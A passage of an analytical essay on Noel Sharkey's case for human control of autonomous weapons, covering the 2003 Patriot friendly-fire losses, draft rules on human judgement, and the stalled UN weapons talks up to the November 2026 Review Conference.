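As an example of the dangers of level 4, Sharkey said that Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. He dated this to 2004, but both losses were in 2003. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) reports that Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Sharkey probably took the mistake from Cummings's article, which refers to "the 2004 war with Iraq".

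The Tornado's loss resembles level 3 at least as much as level 4. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and Hawley blames reliance on the automatic mode for both losses.

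After the first case, commanders kept launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing, but they left the system in automatic mode. In the second case, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The officer did not realise that he was deciding whether to shoot, so the problem was not poor deliberation.

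Both cases had other causes. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault unknown to its crew, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment and the codes for another identification system. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the Patriot losses as evidence that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. Even so, investigators found much that Sharkey would have expected. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that operators were trained to trust largely automatic software, and recommended giving them more oversight and control. An Army general described the operators' job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought that people are very poor at supervising automation in general, partly because they cannot stay alert while nothing happens.

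### Weapons that leave no time to deliberate

Missile defence is also the hardest case for Sharkey's standard. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required specific permission for every shot. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay is unknown, but he thinks a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that tried to control each engagement.

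Sharkey had allowed for some of these weapons in a footnote for the 2014 ICRC meeting, where he wrote that systems such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Mantis, which shoot down incoming munitions, "may be acceptable" against military objects. He argued that they were not fully autonomous because they repeat a few programmed actions from a fixed base, in uncluttered surroundings, while people watch them constantly and can shut them down. The 2018 paper has no such exception, and its rejection of level 4 appears to rule these systems out.

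An exception for weapons that attack only objects would not be enough to make Patriot safe, because Patriot crews in 2003 thought they were shooting at missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same campaign, so even a very rare misclassification could kill a friendly crew. The exception would also have to limit where such weapons operate, as Sharkey's footnote does, and how many crewed aircraft fly nearby.

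His conditions could also call into question weapons that few people would describe as autonomous. Operators could not redirect older cruise missiles after launch, and no one can recall an artillery shell. If "attack" means each shot, these weapons fail his condition that someone must be able to stop the attack. Sharkey could reply that it means the whole bombardment, but the paper does not specify this. Commanders also do not often have the *full* awareness of a target area that he asks for. States could reasonably ask for less demanding wording before accepting the conditions as law.

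The United States preferred a looser standard. Its 2012 policy required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording allows less human involvement when a missile is seconds away and more when the target is in a city. But a commander could arguably satisfy it by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without considering each target. Sharkey asked in 2014 what "appropriate" meant, and in 2018 he listed the phrase among several he considered too crude to describe how people control weapons.

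The Army's experience gives Sharkey some support. Hawley writes that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that no one clearly defined. In practice, the Army could meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls.

A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog questions whether people can have meaningful control over autonomous weapons. It argues that the technology gradually removes the room for moral decisions, partly because of people's cognitive limits when they work with machines. Sharkey would agree about weapons at level 5. He was more optimistic about computer-assisted weapons in general, because he thought psychology could help engineers design interfaces that keep people in charge.

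### The 2026 draft

By July 2026 the GGE had draft rules that were more detailed than the American phrase. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a requirement for "human judgement and control", with four measures to implement it. The draft also requires testing in realistic conditions and prohibits using LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

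Like Sharkey's proposal, this spells out how people are to exercise control. Others had asked for similar things, so the resemblance is not evidence that Sharkey influenced the draft. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross submitted in 2019, held that anyone supervising an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time and a way to intervene. It added that even this was "not a panacea", citing automation bias among other problems.

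The draft also differs from his proposal because it regulates human control *of LAWS*, a combination he had called contradictory. It therefore assumes that states may use some of these weapons. Human Rights Watch had objected that an earlier version required human control without expressly banning systems that inherently lack it. Such a ban would have brought the text closer to Sharkey's position.

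The Red Cross wanted two further limits, based on the target rather than on how carefully a person deliberates. One would ban LAWS that target people. The other would restrict all other LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a civilian bus used by soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. Earlier versions of the text had included this second limit. The ban on targeting people would protect the farmer from a level 5 weapon even if its software rated him as certain to be a fighter. It would probably not protect him at level 3, where an officer approves the strike and the weapon may not count as autonomous. Sharkey's conditions would cover that case, provided states applied them to every weapon that uses a computer to suggest targets.

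## How did he judge the states and the process, and have events borne him out?

Sharkey welcomed the Geneva talks in 2014 and called their outcome a disaster in 2021. Events have supported much of his criticism, especially of Russia. His 2018 allegation that opponents of a treaty were stalling is harder to show, because several of them had other reasons and stated them openly.

### From welcome to warning

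On 13 November 2014 Sharkey told the states parties that ICRAC was "delighted" that they had begun to discuss autonomous weapons. He asked for a Group of Governmental Experts and wanted governments to write and explain national policies. In the statement that ICRAC published, he said that if a state promised to keep a human in the control loop, "we want to know exactly what that means". He also asked whether states were sure that anyone would have a chance to deliberate before a weapon used force. He admitted that it would not be easy to sort acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, but said "surely this is what the CCW is here for".

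The GGE he wanted did not meet until three years later, and he was less patient when he spoke at its first session on 15 November 2017. Some delegates believed that nobody was developing autonomous weapons yet and that no working prototypes existed. Sharkey replied that companies in several countries had announced autonomous fighter jets, tanks, submarines, ships and swarms of small drones. His main example was the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov, which had announced a combat module based on neural networks that could "identify targets and make decisions". According to ICRAC's text, he added, "We cannot verify the truth of such claims", but he thought the underlying technology existed and that armies would deploy it before long.

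He was right that companies were working on these weapons. His forecast about deployment is harder to check. A UN report in 2021 said that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had probably tracked and attacked fleeing fighters in Libya, as Kahn (2021) recounts in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a test in Ukraine two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* attributes the information to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company. One industry executive's account is weak evidence, though it did not flatter his own side. In November 2026, campaigners themselves still spoke of a few uses in combat and no widespread deployment.

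The evidence for Sharkey's Kalashnikov example never became much stronger. In 2023 he told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the company had let the *New York Times* film its targeting system and that two of its drones, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet, were flying in Ukraine. But he was still relying on the manufacturer's account of what the drones could do without an operator.

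In the same 2017 statement, Sharkey asked for at least four weeks of talks in 2018 to discuss human control and start moving towards a treaty. States gave the GGE two weeks, one in April and one in August.

### "Fooled or bullied"

At the second of those sessions, on 29 August 2018, Sharkey read out ICRAC's general statement, which ended by urging states to move towards negotiating a treaty the following year. He then told the chairman he was going off script. He said he meant no offence, but he was "a scientist and not a diplomat" and would speak plainly. He said some of those present had "an interest in slowing down the move towards a ban" while they quickly went on developing the weapons. He asked the others not to be "fooled or bullied" by these tactics, or by "the mudslide of refining definitions", and begged them to act "before it is too late" (ICRAC published the remarks with the prepared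 text).

Sharkey named no state, and not all states were simply for or against a ban. About two dozen countries, including Austria, Brazil and China, wanted a binding prohibition on using the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*. France and Germany led a group that opposed a binding measure but would accept something weaker. These were presumably the states Sharkey still hoped to persuade.

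Less than three months later, most governments at the CCW's annual meeting wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. Russia blocked this and cut the time for talks in 2019, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), a leading member of the campaign. The GGE met for seven days that year, down from ten. Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) gives the dates as 25–29 March and 20–21 August. States did agree in 2019 on non-binding guiding principles as a basis for their work.

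In 2021 the GGE could not agree on a substantive report for the Review Conference. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes much of the failure to Russia and a few other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The chair had to issue the draft as a summary under his own responsibility. In December the conference agreed only to continue the talks, with ten days of meetings in 2022.

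The US representative called this "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled out no outcome. Sharkey was describing the same decision when he told Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, that the conference was "a complete failure, a disaster really". An open mandate suits a government that does not want to be bound, but it gave Sharkey none of what he had been asking for since 2017.

The next two years went no better. Russia blocked the GGE's formal discussions in March 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia*. On the last scheduled day of the May 2023 session, the meeting excluded observer states, international organisations and campaigners at Russia's insistence. According to Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, the session's main conclusion was that states must not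 use autonomous weapons that are incapable of being used lawfully. This was hard to dispute, since the law already forbids such use.

Three weeks later Sharkey told the House of Lords committee that ten years of campaigning at the UN had been "very depressing". This time he named states. He said the United Kingdom could lead on the issue but tended to go along with the United States, and that he often saw the two delegations "huddled in a corner talking together". He also agreed when Moyes said that national rules should follow an international treaty, which Moyes expected within three to five years, or by 2028 at the latest. Sharkey may have been endorsing the principle more than the forecast.

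Sharkey's last known public comment on the talks was at that hearing on 8 June 2023. He has no statement on record about the 2026 Review Conference, and ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) shows that Asaro spoke for the group at the General Assembly's consultations in May 2025. Sharkey may well have attended more meetings than he addressed. According to *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a case study by his university, the University of Sheffield, he represented ICRAC at all the expert meetings and GGE sessions from 2014 to 2019. That would include 2016, when Altmann spoke for the group.

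### The majority grows

While the talks in Geneva stalled, support for action grew in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023, 164 states backed a resolution on the risks of autonomous weapons, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. Another passed by 166 votes to three in December 2024, and a third, which asked the CCW to finish its work with a view to future negotiations, won the support of 156 states in late 2025 (figures from Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting dedicated to the issue in May 2025.

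The GGE held its last session before the Review Conference from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and this time adopted a report. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch found some positive elements in the report, but Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, thought the United States and Russia had heavily watered it down.

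France and Germany had also changed sides. In October 2026 they joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days (five working weeks) of negotiations in 2027, slightly more than Sharkey had requested for 2018.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

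The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video message to work towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". He had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting them.

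Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Israel had signalled beforehand that it was reluctant to accept binding rules, although NPR does not describe what the Israeli delegation did during the week.

Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His sympathies are plain, and some of his information came from corridor conversations. He writes that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The draft now offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an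 alternative to "protocol".

The majority made one concession after another on Friday night. At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer committed anyone to a treaty, because it left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second had been removed.

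Delegates announced the compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. States would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, which could be binding or optional. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

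Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The GGE's previous mandate was to develop only *elements* of an instrument, whereas its new one is to develop the instrument itself. But Sharkey had asked for negotiations on a binding treaty, and after eight more years the states in the CCW still had not agreed to start them.

### Was the delay deliberate?

In 2018 Sharkey accused certain states of slowing the talks so that they could go on developing weapons. There is a lot of evidence that Russia slowed the talks. It opposed negotiations in 2018 and 2026, cut the meeting time, excluded observers and fought over agendas. A government that merely thought a treaty unnecessary could have said so in the debates and let the meetings proceed. But not every procedural dispute was necessarily about weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported before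 the conference that diplomats expected Russia to contest observers' right to speak, with the European Union as the main target. Russia had reasons to do that whatever was on the agenda.

The motive for opposing a ban is less certain. The Associated Press writes that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop high-tech weapons, and Kalashnikov's work is consistent with this. But some governments that supported a treaty were also developing the weapons. According to Kahn, China backed a binding agreement while exporting drones with autonomous attack functions. A state's weapons development is therefore not enough to show why it opposes a ban.

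The consensus rule explains why the majority lost, but not why any state used its veto. It also makes it hard to know what the other opponents would have done without Russia. Once Russia had refused to negotiate, the United States did not need to block the text alone, so nobody knows whether it would have.

Some opponents of a treaty say existing law is enough. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, and the British government also considers that law sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2021), which disagrees, expected much of that year's Review Conference to focus on this question, so even critics of the argument took it seriously. Britain's Ministry of Defence told the House of Lords committee that "there remains a need for a conscious, accountable human actor" to meet the legal requirements. The ministry already holds its own forces to this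 rule, so it could sincerely see little use in a treaty.

Sharkey called the British position "extremely blinkered", because a promise about Britain's own weapons doesn't restrict other countries' weapons. He also told the committee that only about a dozen countries could carry out the legal reviews of new weapons that this approach relies on, and that there was no formal way to test an autonomous weapon for the battlefield. These are good reasons to think the British are wrong, but they don't show that the British are acting in bad faith.

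He was too dismissive of the dispute over definitions. His own evidence to the Lords shows why states might sincerely disagree. He considered the German MANTIS gun acceptable when it shot down mortar shells. But according to the manufacturer's small print, it could also locate where a mortar had been fired from. If it automatically shot back at that spot, without anyone checking for civilians, he would count it as an autonomous weapon. The same product could fall on either side of his line depending on how an army set it up. He described radar-seeking munitions like the Harpy as "cusp" weapons, and Moyes, who coordinated the campaign, put one such system "on the boundaries" of what was acceptable. If campaigners need a category for borderline cases, diplomats will have to discuss those cases too.

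Even a state that believes autonomous weapons are hard to define can use the debate over definitions to delay a ban or weaken it. Kahn reports that China wanted a definition so narrow that a treaty would exclude much of the equipment it was developing.

The 2018 warning only partly fits the events of 2026. Most states saw through the tactics and openly wanted to negotiate, but this made no difference because Russia had a veto in the forum.

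### Should the talks move elsewhere?

Sharkey had drawn a similar conclusion in 2021. He and Verity Coyle of Amnesty International pointed to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which states had negotiated outside the UN after Canada and Norway, respectively, agreed to host. He warned that hosting might cost millions of dollars, which was one reason he did not expect the African Union to volunteer, although it favoured a ban. By then the campaign was looking for a sponsor. According to the University of Sheffield, it had targeted France and Germany because the talks had reached a "stalemate".

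Human Rights Watch (2022) argues that such processes succeeded because the participants shared a purpose, set deadlines and decided by vote. The General Assembly could also decide by vote, with almost every country present. It could address policing too, which Coyle counted as an advantage.

The obvious objection is that the main military powers would not join. The United States never joined the treaties on mines or cluster munitions. Robert Trager, a professor of international relations who attended the 2021 conference, told Kahn that countries would not give up autonomous weapons if they expected an adversary to acquire them. Pakistan supported a treaty but said that, without a ban covering everyone, it needed the weapons to counter India. A treaty without the great powers might therefore also lose some of its smaller supporters. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by Ploughshares, a Canadian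 member of the campaign, concedes that few states are prepared to prohibit capabilities they regard as the future of war.

However, staying in the CCW would not solve this, since Russia could let a protocol pass and then decline to join it. The major powers help write the text there, but they have used that position to block any text.

Supporters of a separate treaty also argue that it would influence countries that don't join. After the mine treaty, many manufacturers stopped making anti-personnel mines, and in 2014 the United States promised not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration cancelled that policy in 2020, so a treaty's influence on non-members may not last.

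A treaty that only some states joined would address some of Sharkey's concerns better than others. Its members would at least refrain from delegating the decision to kill, which matters if delegating it is wrong in itself. The treaty would do much less about an arms race, since the countries most likely to race would not be members.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, suggested bringing those countries in another way, by banning only small autonomous weapons designed mainly to target individual people. Terrorists could use swarms of these for mass murder, so even the United States and Russia had an interest in keeping them from spreading. Sharkey told Kahn that this was a fringe view and that the campaign was just as worried about large drones that could cross an ocean and bomb civilians. He was right that a narrower ban would leave out dangerous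 weapons, but his reported reply does not address the argument that the great powers might agree to it.
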